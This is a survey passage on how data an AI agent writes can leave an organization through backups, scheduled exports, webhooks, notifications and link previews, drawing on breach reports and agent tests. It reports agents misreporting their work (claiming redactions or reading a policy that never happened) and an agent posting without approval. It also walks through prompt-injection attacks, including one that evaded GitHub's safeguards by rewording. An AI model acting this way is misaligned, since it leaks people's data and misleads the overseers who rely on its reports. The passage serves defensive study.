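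Replication has a similar gap. It copies data but not the commands that define a database's structure, as PostgreSQL's *Restrictions* explains. Those commands include any that create row rules, so an administrator who adds a row rule to the source also has to add it to the replica.

### Copies that outlast a deletion

On Tuesday morning a colleague notices the bank account number and deletes it from the ticket. Whether it also disappears elsewhere depends on the kind of copy:

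| Copy | What happens to the number |
|---|---|
| Warehouse table that the nightly job overwrites | The next run replaces it, if the job copies that ticket again |
| Warehouse table to which the job appends | Monday's row stays, and a corrected row may join it |
| Replica that receives every change | The deletion follows |
| Extract already with the vendor | The number stays until the vendor removes it |
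| Snapshot or backup taken on Monday night | The number stays as long as the company keeps that copy |

Overwriting and appending are options in the same BigQuery menu, and whoever chose between them was probably thinking about reports. A company has no such easy choice with backups, because it keeps them partly to undo deletions. If it keeps monthly backups for a year, it may also keep the bank account number for a year.

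A database snapshot can also include older backups stored inside the database. *Publicly Exposed AWS Document DB Snapshots* (ramimac, May 2024) describes a public snapshot of a cinema chain's database from March 2024. Some of its tables were named as backups from 2021 and 2022, including one of payment card tokens. Someone had apparently saved those tables in the database before making a change.

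### Delay and ordinary logs

If the agent writes the note on Monday and the weekly extract leaves on Friday, the write and the delivery are four days apart. Monday's ticket system log shows the agent adding a note, as it does all day. The warehouse log shows the same query as every other night. Snowflake records that query under the name of the system service by default. A company can run the task as a named user to get a clearer record, but that name identifies the job's user, not the agent. Friday's delivery log shows a file of about the usual size going to the usual vendor, because a bank account number adds only a few characters.

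An investigator could connect the three entries through the ticket number, but only if they knew that the jobs form a chain and still had all three logs. With a backup, the gap can be far longer, so the ticket system may have deleted its log before anyone outside opens the copy. But the delay helps a defender who acts quickly. In this example, the company has eleven hours to remove the number before the first copy is made.

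Security teams already watch for scheduled and cloud-to-cloud transfers by attackers. MITRE, an American non-profit, catalogues attackers' methods in a public reference called ATT&CK. Its entry *Scheduled Transfer* (2017) covers attackers who time their transfers to blend in with normal activity. Another entry, *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019), covers attackers who share data or backups with an account they control at the victim's own cloud provider, which a defender who looks only for large transfers out of the cloud may miss. Neither entry lists an AI agent among its examples, and both concern transfers that an attacker sets up, whereas the support company set up its weekly extract itself.

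That difference makes detection harder. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Scheduled Transfer and Recurrent Exfiltration Patterns* (2025) recommends looking for scheduled processes that send data to the same outside destinations at regular times. The weekly extract fits this description, so a security team would have to exempt it to avoid an alert every Friday. The exemption would also cover anything the agent had written into the file.

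### Backups that outsiders reached

The best-documented exposure of a backup happened at LastPass, which sells a password manager, and is described in the UK data protection regulator's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (ICO, 2025). LastPass ran its live service in its own data centres and routinely backed up the database to Amazon's cloud storage. Between 19 August and 22 September 2022, an attacker copied the backup database, which held personal data of 1,631,410 UK customers, including names, billing addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. Customers' stored passwords had a further layer of encryption, and the regulator saw no evidence that anyone had read them.

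LastPass had encrypted the backup and controlled the key, but four senior employees stored a key needed to unlock the backup in their work password vaults. Company policy let staff open those vaults on personal devices. The attacker compromised one employee's home computer and captured a master password that opened both their personal and work accounts. The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283 for allowing personal devices and linked accounts. Encryption therefore protects a backup only as well as the company protects the key.

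LastPass was also slow to notice the theft. An automated alert on 15 October went to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff from a sister business, and LastPass's security team didn't learn of the alert until 2 November. On 15 December, almost three months after the copying ended, Amazon confirmed that the attacker had taken the backup.

The cinema chain's exposure was simpler, because someone at Cinemark Brazil, or working for it, had made the snapshot public. It held about 3.5 terabytes, including 8.4 million user records going back to around 2010. ramimac tried to reach the company for a week before publishing the finding, and the company closed the access the day it was published. Neither the LastPass nor the Cinemark case involved an AI agent.

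Wider counts suggest that public backups are common, though many may be harmless. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that researchers at the security firm Mitiga found 2,783 public snapshots of Amazon databases in one month, 810 of which stayed public all month. VentureBeat described a snapshot from the same research that was public for about four hours in October 2022. It held a 2016 database, apparently from a dating app, with private messages and the details of about 2,200 users. But ramimac found 52 public snapshots of the type that Cinemark used, set aside 30 whose names suggested tests or examples, and found data in only one of the other 22. *Stratosphere* (2023), a study of public cloud storage, counted 683,000 database exports and 99,400 backup files. It identified them by file type, so its counts also give little indication of how many files held anything sensitive.

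There appears to be no public case of text from an AI agent leaving an organization through an existing scheduled job or backup. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because its logs would look ordinary. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) comes closest, with 22 test tasks in which a user asks an agent to send or upload data that happens to contain credentials. These agents have tools for sending data out, but the credentials also remain in a local log of their tool calls. A company that removed the sending tools would still need to know whether a backup copies that log.

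## Webhooks, automation rules and notifications

The support company's webhook runs whenever something changes in the ticket system, including when the agent adds a note. If the note contains a bank account number, the company may have hours to keep it out of the warehouse before the nightly job runs, but the contractor may see it in the chat channel within seconds.

### From an event to a message

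An automation of this kind starts with an event, a change that one system reports to other software. Atlassian's *Configure notification schemes* lists the events that can generate emails in Jira, a widely used ticket system. They include creating, updating, assigning, closing and commenting on a ticket. The type of event doesn't depend on who acted, so a comment from an agent is the same event as a comment from a person.

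A rule connects an event to an action. A webhook's action is always to send a message. Other automations, called trigger-action rules, can also check a condition, such as whether a ticket is urgent, and can take other actions, such as adding a row to a spreadsheet.

Whoever sets up the rule also chooses or accepts the data that the message includes. If the message contains only a ticket number, the receiving service has to request the rest, and the ticket system can then check whether that service's account may read the ticket. If the message contains the note itself, the service doesn't need to make that request, so the ticket system doesn't make the check. The support company's webhook includes the note, which is more convenient because the chat service can display it immediately.

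To act in another system, the software that runs the rule needs a credential which that system accepts. The agent does not have this credential. Trigger-action platforms, which run rules between other companies' services, usually store OAuth tokens, which let one service use a person's account on another without knowing the password. *Decoupled-IFTTT* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2017) describes how a platform gets a token. When a user asks to connect a cloud drive, for example, the drive's website shows the access the platform is requesting. If the user accepts, the platform stores the resulting token and presents it whenever a rule runs. For a chat webhook, the address itself is often the only credential, so anyone who knows it can post.

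The destination is also part of the rule's settings. The agent doesn't choose it and usually can't see it.

When an outside platform runs the rule, the platform is also a destination for the data. Chen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2020), in *Data Privacy in Trigger-Action Systems*, trace a rule that sends a text message whenever an email contains the word "confidential". The mail service sends each email to the platform, which searches it for the word and, if it finds it, passes the subject line and the sender's address to a texting service. The platform therefore also receives emails that don't contain the word. Likewise, if an outside platform checks the condition for an arrow labelled "urgent tickets only" in a defender's flow graph, the platform receives every ticket and sends only the urgent ones to the chat channel. The graph then needs a separate point for the platform.

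Chen and colleagues built a prototype platform that runs rules without being able to read the data. It could handle the 500 most-used rules on IFTTT, a popular consumer platform, but rules took 55% longer on average and the system processed 59% fewer in a given time. The design would keep the data from the platform's operator, but if a rule sends a text message, the texting service and the person with the phone would still receive it.

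### The author of the rule and the agent that sets it off

Suppose a support manager set up the webhook in 2023, when only employees wrote ticket notes. The manager knew roughly what the notes contained and thought it was fine for a contractor to read them. When the company deployed the agent in 2026, nobody had a reason to revisit the webhook's settings. The agent's notes therefore go to the contractor too, although the manager's decision was based on notes written by employees.

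The account that carries out a rule may belong to neither the manager nor the agent. Atlassian's *Automation Rule Actor vs Automation Rule Owner* distinguishes the owner, who creates a Jira rule, from the actor, the account that performs its action. The owner gets an email when the rule throws an error, so if a rule runs for years without an error, there may be nothing to remind anyone that it exists.

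By default, the actor for a Jira automation rule is a built-in user called "Automation for Jira", according to Atlassian's *Automation basics*, and a ticket's history shows that name beside any change the rule makes. An investigator reading the history would have to open the rule to find its owner and check the preceding entries to work out that the agent triggered it.

The actor may also have far more access than either of them. An entry in Atlassian's issue tracker, *Mention in the Jira Automation documentation how exactly permissions work (lookup issues)*, reports that the default actor has permissions on all projects, so a rule can email ticket information to someone who isn't allowed to see it. It seems, then, that an agent with access to one project could trigger a rule that reads from several others.

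Rules in Jira's older service desk automation run as the project administrator by default, but Atlassian's *Update Run-As User for JSM Cloud Legacy Automation* explains that a rule can instead run as the user who triggered it. With that setting, the agent's narrow permissions should also limit what the rule can look up, so a permission review would cover more of what happens after the agent writes. However, rules would start failing for people with little access, which is presumably one reason to give automations their own account. The setting also wouldn't protect the note itself, since the agent can read what it has just written.

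### What researchers measured on IFTTT

There appears to be no public count of how many automations inside companies send sensitive data to outsiders. The best measurements come from studies of IFTTT ("If This Then That"), a service that links people's online accounts and home devices. Researchers could collect its rules in bulk because users publish many of them. The studies appeared between 2017 and 2020, and most of the rules concern social media, phones and household gadgets. The findings are still relevant to businesses because Fernandes and colleagues found that Zapier and Microsoft Flow (now Power Automate), which companies use for office work, share IFTTT's design principles.

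In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017) examined 19,323 distinct rules that were public in May 2016. They labelled each trigger and action by who could learn about it, using a lattice like Denning's. The labels were private, public, and two in between, one for people near a device and one for a limited group online. A rule violated secrecy if it moved information to people outside the original audience. For example, one rule published every photo from a phone's front camera.

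The researchers found that 49.9% of the rules were potentially unsafe. This includes rules that let a less trusted source control something, such as a stranger's post that changes the user's wallpaper. Counting only secrecy violations, the share was about 27%. When the audience depended on a setting the researchers couldn't see, they allowed for the wider audience, so a cloud folder could count as shared. About 18% of the rules violated secrecy under every possible setting.

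In 84% of the secrecy violations, the information reached a limited group, such as a user's Facebook friends, rather than the general public. Surbatovich and colleagues thought users may not have noticed or minded when such a group could see their data. The support company's chat channel also has a limited audience, made up of colleagues and one outsider.

Bastys, Balliu and Sabelfeld (2018), in *If This Then What?*, studied a much larger set of 279,828 IFTTT rules and found that 30% may violate privacy. This figure is close to the earlier one, but they examined what a malicious author could extract from people who install a published rule, whereas Surbatovich and colleagues looked at rules that work as described.

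Chen and colleagues classified 320,000 IFTTT rules by the sensitivity of the data that triggers them. Of the rules people had installed, 61% had a private trigger, such as an email, a calendar entry or a location, even though public triggers were more numerous in the catalogue. The 61% measures how much private information these platforms handle. It doesn't show that any of it reached the wrong person, since a rule that saves a user's email attachments to their own folder would also count.

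A later study suggests that most flagged rules are harmless in practice. Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020), in *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, collected 732 rules from 28 people and asked how they used them. The automated analysis flagged about 57% for secrecy or integrity, much as before. After considering each rule in context, the researchers concluded that just over 3% of all the rules, or about a tenth of those flagged for secrecy, could lead to harm through lost secrecy. The sample was small and came from home-automation message boards, so it may overrepresent people who understand their own rules.

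A company that labels its automations should therefore expect many false alarms, but it shouldn't assume that its rate of harm will be as low as 3%. Home users mostly pick the source, destination and audience for their own data, whereas the support manager made those choices about the data of customers who don't know the webhook exists. Cobb and colleagues found a similar problem that the labels had missed. Many household rules monitored "incidental users", such as relatives and neighbours, who might not realize that someone else's devices were recording them.

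Fernandes and colleagues examined the credentials IFTTT uses rather than its rules. Of 128 services that connected to IFTTT, 122 made the user accept all the requested access or none. The researchers tested 24 connections in depth, and 18 could do things that none of their rules needed. For example, IFTTT's rules for Google Drive could only add files and text, but its token could also delete files. To fix this, the researchers designed tokens that each work for only one rule, which added less than 15 milliseconds per run.

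Such a token would limit the damage if someone broke into the platform, but the automation could still pass on the agent's notes, just as the nightly job could with a narrow role.

### Harmless rules that combine

One rule's action can be another rule's trigger. Surbatovich and colleagues give an example with two rules. When the user is tagged in a Facebook photo, the first rule saves the photo to an album on the user's phone. The second publishes every new photo in that album on Flickr. Anyone who can tag the user can therefore put a picture on the user's public Flickr page.

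The researchers had no data on which rules each person used together, so they simulated this by drawing sets of 20, 30 and 40 rules, favouring popular ones. They repeated each draw 500 times. On average, sets of 20 contained 0.3 chains, sets of 30 contained 1.2 to 1.7 depending on the method, and sets of 40 contained 2.0. Nearly all the chains had just two rules, and more than half included a rule that was already unsafe on its own.

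Rules that are harmless on their own can also leak information when chained. In *SAFECHAIN*, Hsu, Chiang and Hsiao (2019) found examples among the rules on IFTTT's website in April 2018. One rule puts the water heater into vacation mode when the thermostat is set to "away". Another turns off the lights when the water heater enters vacation mode. Each saves energy, but together they let someone in the street work out that the house is empty. The researchers didn't know whether any household had installed both. They point out that unsafe chains are harder to find when different people write the rules, or when one person writes them at different times.

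Different people nearly always write a company's automation rules. Suppose the support desk has a rule that creates a task for the finance team whenever a ticket note mentions a refund, and copies the note into the task. The finance team has its own rule that posts new tasks to a chat channel it shares with an outside accounting firm. The support desk's rule only sends data within the company, and the finance team wrote its rule with invoices in mind. When the agent includes a customer's bank details in a note about a refund, the accounting firm receives them.

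The plain search described earlier would find this path, as long as both rules are in the flow graph. SAFECHAIN uses a more detailed method called model checking. It treats every combination of device settings as a state and every rule as a step from one state to another, then looks for a sequence of steps that gives an outsider control or information they shouldn't have. This method accounts for conditions and timing. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of settings, but SAFECHAIN leaves out redundant checks, so it could verify 300 rules in less than a second, a job that could otherwise take more than 15 minutes.

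That is fast enough for a company with a few hundred automations. But the support desk's rule is stored in the ticket system and the finance team's may be in a different product, so an analyst has to collect both before any tool can check the combination.

### Who receives a notification

The person who sets up a webhook chooses the address that receives the data. A notification rule more often specifies a role, such as ticket watcher, and other people later decide who has that role, so the audience can grow without anyone editing the rule.

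A member of Atlassian's user forum, replying to Parker in *I want to receive an email notification when someone makes a comment*, explains that administrators can set each Jira event to notify the ticket's reporter, assignee and watchers. A reply to Reddy (2018), in *Is there a way to tag all watchers (like @here)*, says that when the setting for updates includes "All Watchers", every watcher automatically gets an email. If a support engineer adds a supplier as a watcher to get help with one fault, the supplier may also receive whatever the agent writes on that ticket later.

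On a support desk, the reporter is often the customer. If the company's settings emailed all comments to reporters, and the ticket system didn't keep the agent's notes internal, the agent could in effect email the reporter, but no one else. Atlassian counts deleting a comment as an update to the ticket, so deleting the one with the bank account number may send everyone another email, and the first email would still be in their inboxes.

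Recipients may also have set their mailboxes to forward mail automatically. Microsoft 365 originally allowed automatic forwarding to outside addresses by default, but Microsoft gradually changed the default to block it for all customers. Administrators can turn it back on. The setting does not affect forwarding within the organization, so a notification can still pass through several internal mailboxes.

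The block also depends on how a message was forwarded. When Microsoft introduced controls for forwarding from Power Automate, Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Block Email Forwarding from Power Automate* (2020) reported that the service had at first ignored Exchange's limits on forwarding. Microsoft's *Email exfiltration controls for connectors* explains that Exchange recognizes ordinary forwarding by a marker in the message's header. Power Automate adds a different marker, so administrators can write a separate rule that blocks its messages and exempt particular automations from it.

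Security checklists require mail forwarding to be turned off in several places. Tenable's *6.2.1 (L1) Ensure all forms of mail forwarding are blocked and/or disabled* has separate steps for rules that redirect mail and for the outbound policy. In *Microsoft Exchange Online*, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tells administrators to turn off forwarding in the default settings for outside domains and repeat this for every other domain on the list. An administrator who says that forwarding is off may have turned off one mechanism but not another, so a flow graph should show each mechanism as a separate arrow.

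Other places where an agent's text may appear have similar settings. The details vary between products, but they usually work like this:

| Where the text appears | Who can add readers | What a new reader can see |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket emails | Anyone who may add a watcher | Later emails |
| Shared calendar | The calendar's owner | Existing events too, in as much detail as the owner allows |
| Chat channel | Anyone who may invite guests | Later messages and often earlier ones |
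| Shared folder | The folder's owner, and sometimes its editors | Everything already in it |

Suppose the support agent could also book callbacks and put the reason for each call in the calendar entry. A colleague who shares that calendar with an outside partner may show only when staff are busy or the full text of each entry. The agent's tool works the same way in both cases. Surbatovich and colleagues faced the same problem in analyzing a rule that uploads a file to Google Drive when the user arrives somewhere. The rule is safe if the folder is private, but if the user shares it with housemates, they learn where the user is. An analyst therefore has to check who can see the folder as well as read the rule's description.

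The last column of the table affects how far back a review has to go. A guest who joins a chat channel in December may be able to scroll back to a note that the webhook posted in June, even if the company correctly judged in June that everyone in the channel was entitled to read it.

Link previews can send data out even when only the intended people can read the message. Many chat services show a title and picture from any page that a message links to. To get them, the service requests the page, and whoever runs the site receives the full web address, including any data in it. Willison's example of a displayed link, described earlier, needed a person to click, but a chat service can request the page for a preview as soon as the webhook posts the agent's note. Readers lose very little if previews are turned off in channels that receive automated posts.

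### Agents inside automations

On newer platforms, an AI agent can be a step in the automation. GitHub Actions runs workflows (sequences of automated tasks) when an event, such as a new comment, occurs in a software project. n8n links business services in much the same way. Both can now pass an event's text to an agent and let it act on the result.

In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for hijackable workflows, in which an outsider's text could make the agent misuse access that the outsider doesn't have. They collected 112,568 GitHub workflows from projects active in the year to March 2026 and all 9,154 public templates from n8n's gallery. Of these, 4,174 workflows and eight templates were hijackable. On GitHub, the hijacks mainly leaked credentials. The researchers ran the workflows in private copies with fake secrets, so the attacks worked on real designs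 but exposed no real data. GitHub, Google and Anthropic were among the companies that responded with acknowledgements, fixes or rewards.

The counts amount to 3.7% of the GitHub workflows and about 0.1% of the n8n templates. The researchers selected projects by recent activity and apparently not by whether they used an agent, so the rate among workflows with an agent is probably higher. The GitHub cases involved only 15 reusable components, including official ones for the coding agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI, so fixing one component can protect many projects. The n8n figure is harder to interpret because users copy and change templates, and the study didn't count the automations that people run.

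Unlike the support-desk agent, which only writes text that starts an automation elsewhere, these agents run inside the automation, often with access to credentials and tools that can use them. But the researchers also looked for leaked secrets in ordinary GitHub comments. Anyone can read the comments on a public project, so an agent allowed only to comment there can disclose data without a webhook or a copying job. Fendley and colleagues therefore recommend limiting not only network access but also comments and writes to connected services. On a private project, only members can read the comments, but if someone makes the project public, the old comments become public too.

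## What tests and incidents with AI agents show

Data that an AI agent has handled can leave an organization in three main ways. The agent may send the data out with one of its own tools, such as email. It may write the data somewhere outsiders can already read, such as a public web page. Or it may write the data somewhere that looks internal, and other software may then move it outside the organization, as the nightly job and weekly extract do at the hypothetical support company.

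Apart from the cases already described, ten public tests, demonstrations and incidents are documented well enough to sort in this way. In two, the agent used its own sending tool, and in four it wrote in a place that outsiders could read. One large evaluation included both routes. In two more cases, other software requested a link or an image that the agent had written, and the request carried the data out. In the remaining case, too many employees could read sensitive data, but none of it is known to have left the company. None of the ten involved a scheduled job, a webhook or a backup.

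The count leaves out break-ins, such as the attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It also depends on what researchers and companies choose to publish, so it is a poor measure of how often each kind of leak happens.

### Twelve office tasks without an attacker

In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea reported a joint test of agents doing routine work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 tasks, including welcoming new employees, handling refunds, booking a flight and writing public help articles. No attacker takes part, but each task exposes the agent to sensitive data. For example, the files an agent needs for a new employee's handover also contain the previous employee's passwords and health information.

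Each institute developed six of the tasks, and both ran all 12 in environments they had built separately. The agents could use tools such as databases, email, calendars and the chat service Slack. The institutes didn't filter what these tools returned, so an agent that opened a code project also found files unrelated to its task and had to decide what to read and what to pass on.

The institutes tested three large models without naming them. Models A and B are closed, and Model C has weights that anyone can download. Each model attempted each task ten times in each environment, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model played the human user and graded the runs against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task. Some criteria covered correctness and others covered safety, such as whether any email disclosed an API key (a password that one program uses to access another). The grader examined the agent's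 tool calls as well as its answers. A criterion about an email didn't count if the agent never sent that email.

Baek and colleagues sorted the failures into five types:

- **Data awareness:** the agent mishandles data that is sensitive anywhere, such as a password.
- **Audience awareness:** the agent gives information to the wrong people or puts it in the wrong place.
- **Policy compliance:** the agent breaks an explicit rule about handling data.
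- **Data minimization:** the agent retrieves or passes on more than the task needs.
- **Access-boundary awareness:** the agent uses records or systems outside its task.

The support agent that copies a bank account number into a ticket note fails at data minimization, and perhaps at audience awareness too.

The next table combines the results for all 12 tasks. It leaves out 17 runs in Singapore's environment that reached a length limit, and the "fully safe" column also leaves out runs in which no safety criterion applied.

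| Model | Environment | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Singapore | 54% | 49% | 19% |
| A | Korea | 56% | 49% | 18% |
| B | Singapore | 66% | 81% | 48% |
| B | Korea | 51% | 77% | 33% |
| C | Singapore | 57% | 46% | 21% |
| C | Korea | 47% | 43% | 23% |

No model was both fully correct and fully safe throughout. Most failures were partial, since every model met about 80% or more of the safety criteria on each institute's tasks, but a run that meets nine out of ten criteria may still have leaked a password. Model B did best on safety in both environments. All 20 of its runs were fully correct and safe on one task, onboarding employees under a data-sharing policy.

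Agents could do a task correctly and still handle its data unsafely. In one task, the agent queried a database of software vulnerabilities and wrote up the results where the public could see them. In Korea's environment, all three models met at least 97% of the correctness criteria for this task, but only 10% of runs were fully safe.

The scores are rough. On Singapore's six tasks, Model B was fully correct in 58% of runs in one environment and 35% in the other, although the tasks were nominally the same. The grading seems more reliable. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the grader on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. In one disputed run, an agent read only the titles of some software issues and never opened the text containing the secrets. The grader gave it credit for protecting them, but the human reviewer thought the run had tested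 nothing.

These percentages show that leaks are common when agents have the opportunity, even with capable models and no attacker. They aren't estimates of how often a company's agent would leak data in a normal week, because the institutes deliberately placed secrets in the agents' path.

### Misjudging the audience

The agents were generally good at recognizing passwords and API keys. They had more trouble with information that only some people are allowed to see.

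In the delivery task, a customer asks about a late laptop and keeps pressing the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which the company doesn't share with customers. In Singapore's environment, Models A and C met every correctness criterion but fewer than half of the safety criteria, and none of their runs was fully safe. Model B met all the safety criteria. The supplier's name is harmless in the company's records, and the agent needed those records to answer the question about the laptop.

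In two other tasks, agents had to use internal material to write a public report on recent software work and a set of public help articles based on support records. In both, some agents published customer information they should have anonymized. On the help articles in Korea's environment, Model A met all the correctness criteria but only 58% of the safety criteria. Model B also met all the correctness criteria and met 97% of the safety criteria, so the task could be done without the leak.

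In the partner task, an agent passes a customer's request to two outside companies through separate chat channels. The company that registers the customer may see the contract plan and payment status, but not the customer's name or address. The delivery company needs the name and address, but must not see the contract details or learn that the customer is a VIP. In Denning's terms, neither company's label includes the other's, so no single message is right for both. The agent has to read a file of channel guidelines and write a separate message for each company.

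In a technical support task, the agent could escalate a customer's problem by emailing a support engineer. In some runs, it included the customer's personal access tokens, which work like passwords. Baek and colleagues counted this as a failure even though the email was internal. This part of the evaluation is the closest to the support agent's ticket note, because a mailbox backup or forwarding rule could copy such an email elsewhere. The grader checked what the agent wrote and whom it addressed, but not where the text might go next.

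In these tasks the agent could usually work out the audience from an email address, a channel name or a written policy. Agents that misjudge a visible audience seem unlikely to do better with one they can't see, such as the readers of the weekly extract, but nobody appears to have tested this. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that agents put sensitive text where it doesn't belong, but only indirect evidence about the data flows that might then copy it.

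### Leaks that the agent's answer doesn't show

An agent's own reports about its work may not reveal such mistakes. In one refund run, an agent noted that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flag, then included the flag in a message to the customer and afterwards recorded that it had revealed nothing. Baek and colleagues also saw agents report emails, uploads and redactions that never happened.

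The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), which covers an earlier round of testing with different models, describes a similar case. An agent got an error when it tried to open the company's data-sharing policy. It said it had read the file, but it had made up a policy and followed that instead. A manager who read only the agent's summary would have believed that it had followed the company's policy.

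Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, compared an agent's answers with its network traffic. They gave a small open model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, a tool for making web requests and put a secret in the text it was working from. The user asked only for a summary of a web page, but the page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address. The researchers ran a server at that address and counted what arrived.

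Requests reached the server in 423 of 480 runs (88%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer the user saw looked harmless. None of the 120 comparison runs with ordinary pages produced a request to the server, so the traffic was a reliable sign of the attack.

Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attack easy, with minimal instructions and the secret in plain view. Their 88% therefore isn't a forecast for a current business agent, which would normally use a much stronger model. They suggest that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they didn't test any, and the 2026 trial of Claude models described earlier suggests the opposite. The gap between an agent's answer and its traffic should also occur in other agents, since tool calls are separate from the final answer and nothing forces the answer to mention them.

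The gap is even wider for the support company, because the bank account number would appear only in the traffic of the machine that delivers the weekly extract, not in the agent's. Lan and colleagues' result supports checking what leaves the network, but it isn't an example of data leaving through an existing flow, because their agent used its own sending tool.

### Separate permissions that combine

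A company can try to reduce the risk by splitting work among several agents, so that the one that reads private data can't send anything. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested such an arrangement in *OMNI-LEAK*. A central agent, the orchestrator, receives the user's request and passes parts of it to specialist agents. One specialist can query an employee database, and another can send emails but can't query the database.

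The database has a public table and a private one, which holds employees' Social Security numbers. The database agent can read the private table only when working for a user who has permission to see it. The attacker doesn't have that permission but can write text in the public table.

When an authorized user asked an ordinary question that led the database agent to the planted text, the agent could also fetch the private numbers. The orchestrator then passed them to the email agent, which sent them to the attacker. Each access check worked as designed, because the user was entitled to the data. A reviewer who checked each agent separately would find that the database agent had no email tool and the email agent couldn't read the database.

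Naik and colleagues ran five models 3,000 times each, and four leaked the numbers at least once. GPT-4.1 mini leaked them about once every four to nine requests, depending on the database and the attack. o4-mini leaked them only with the smallest database, about once every 500 requests. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in this arrangement. All five models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the individual rates matter less than how the agents' permissions combined.

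Leaks still occurred about once in every 6 to 16 requests when the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini did the specialists' work. GPT-4.1 mini had rephrased the planted instruction on the way, so the text that reached the orchestrator no longer looked suspicious. This is another case of text losing signs of its origin as it moves between systems.

The researchers also tested a version without an email agent, in which the planted text was meant to get the private data copied into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4 did leak in this version, about once in 78 requests with the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 with the larger ones. Naik and colleagues hypothesize that its training may have made it wary of suspicious emails. If they are right, a model's caution about sending data may not extend to writing it where others can read it, which is the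 only thing the support agent can do.

*OMNI-LEAK* is strong evidence for examining whole data paths instead of single accounts. In its main version, the last step still uses an agent's email tool, so the paper supports the claim about existing data flows only by analogy.

### Writing where outsiders can already read

Some agents have made internal material public without any attack. *When your AI agent publishes internal data* is Olejnik's first-hand account of an incident on his site, ClawdINT, where AI agents publish assessments of current events. About a week after the site opened, an agent published a well-structured assessment based on a cybersecurity firm's internal platform, and it credited the source correctly. Someone from the firm asked Olejnik to remove the assessment, and he did so immediately. The agent apparently had access to both the internal platform and the public site,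 and it treated the internal material like any other information. Because the agent posted directly to a public site, the case is evidence about who can read an agent's output, not about existing data flows carrying data out.

The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's April 2026 report on one of its models, describes another case in which an agent itself mistakenly published material. An earlier version of the model prepared some code-related material for an employee and posted it as a public page on GitHub, which the employee had not intended.

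An outsider can also cause this kind of disclosure. In July 2026 the security firm Noma demonstrated an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs an AI agent in response to events in a software project. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the agent could read an organization's public and private projects and reply to issues (reports or requests that users post). Noma disguised an issue as a request from a sales executive and posted it in a public project. The agent replied with a public comment containing a file from a private project.

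Noma got past GitHub's safeguards against this by rewording the request, as SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* also reports. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the result to a badly configured workflow, so it may not apply to projects with narrower settings. As with the public comments that Fendley and colleagues studied, outsiders could read this comment without it being copied elsewhere, so the case isn't evidence about existing data flows.

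An earlier demonstration, from May 2025, used an agent connected to a user's GitHub account. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes how a planted issue led the agent to list the names of the user's private projects in a public pull request (a proposed change to a project's files). Attackers have since tried similar injections in real public projects. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (2026) describes attempts against AI workflows from several vendors, including one hidden in a part of an issue that browsers don't display. These attempts are weaker evidence than a confirmed leak.

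### An internal post at Meta

In another case from 2026, an agent's post had serious effects through somebody else's access. A Meta employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. As The Information first reported, the agent posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours some staff could reach company and user data they were not authorized to see.

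Meta confirmed the incident, which it had given its second-highest severity rating. A company spokesperson said in The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent had only posted a response. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

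The agent's own permissions did not limit the consequences of what it wrote, although as far as is known the incident did not involve exfiltration. The employee had the access to make the change, much as the nightly job has the access to copy a ticket. But as Meta's spokesperson pointed out, a person can check advice before acting on it, which a copying job can't do. The incident is therefore related to the problem of existing data flows but isn't an example of it.

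### Software that carries the text out

Automatic link previews in chat services, described earlier, are the closest public example of an existing data flow that can carry data out from an agent. In February 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that these previews could expose data from agents that people use through messaging apps. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that was exposed by default when used through Telegram. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams among the services at risk.

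The basic problem was already public in 2024, when Willison's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (2024) relayed a warning from the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger noted that software posting to Slack can turn off link previews for its own messages. Companies that set up a chat agent two years later may not have known that they needed to turn them off.

A similar flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, allowed hidden instructions to make it leak private code through images in its replies, according to the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. GitHub fixed the flaw by turning off images in the chat.

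In both cases the agent only had to write something, and a convenience feature sent the data. This is direct evidence that a review of an agent's sending tools can miss a way for data to leave. The support company's weekly extract always goes to the analytics vendor, whereas a preview goes to whatever address is in the link, so an attacker can choose who receives the data. Both demonstrations also relied on injected instructions, while the support agent could disclose a bank account number by mistake.

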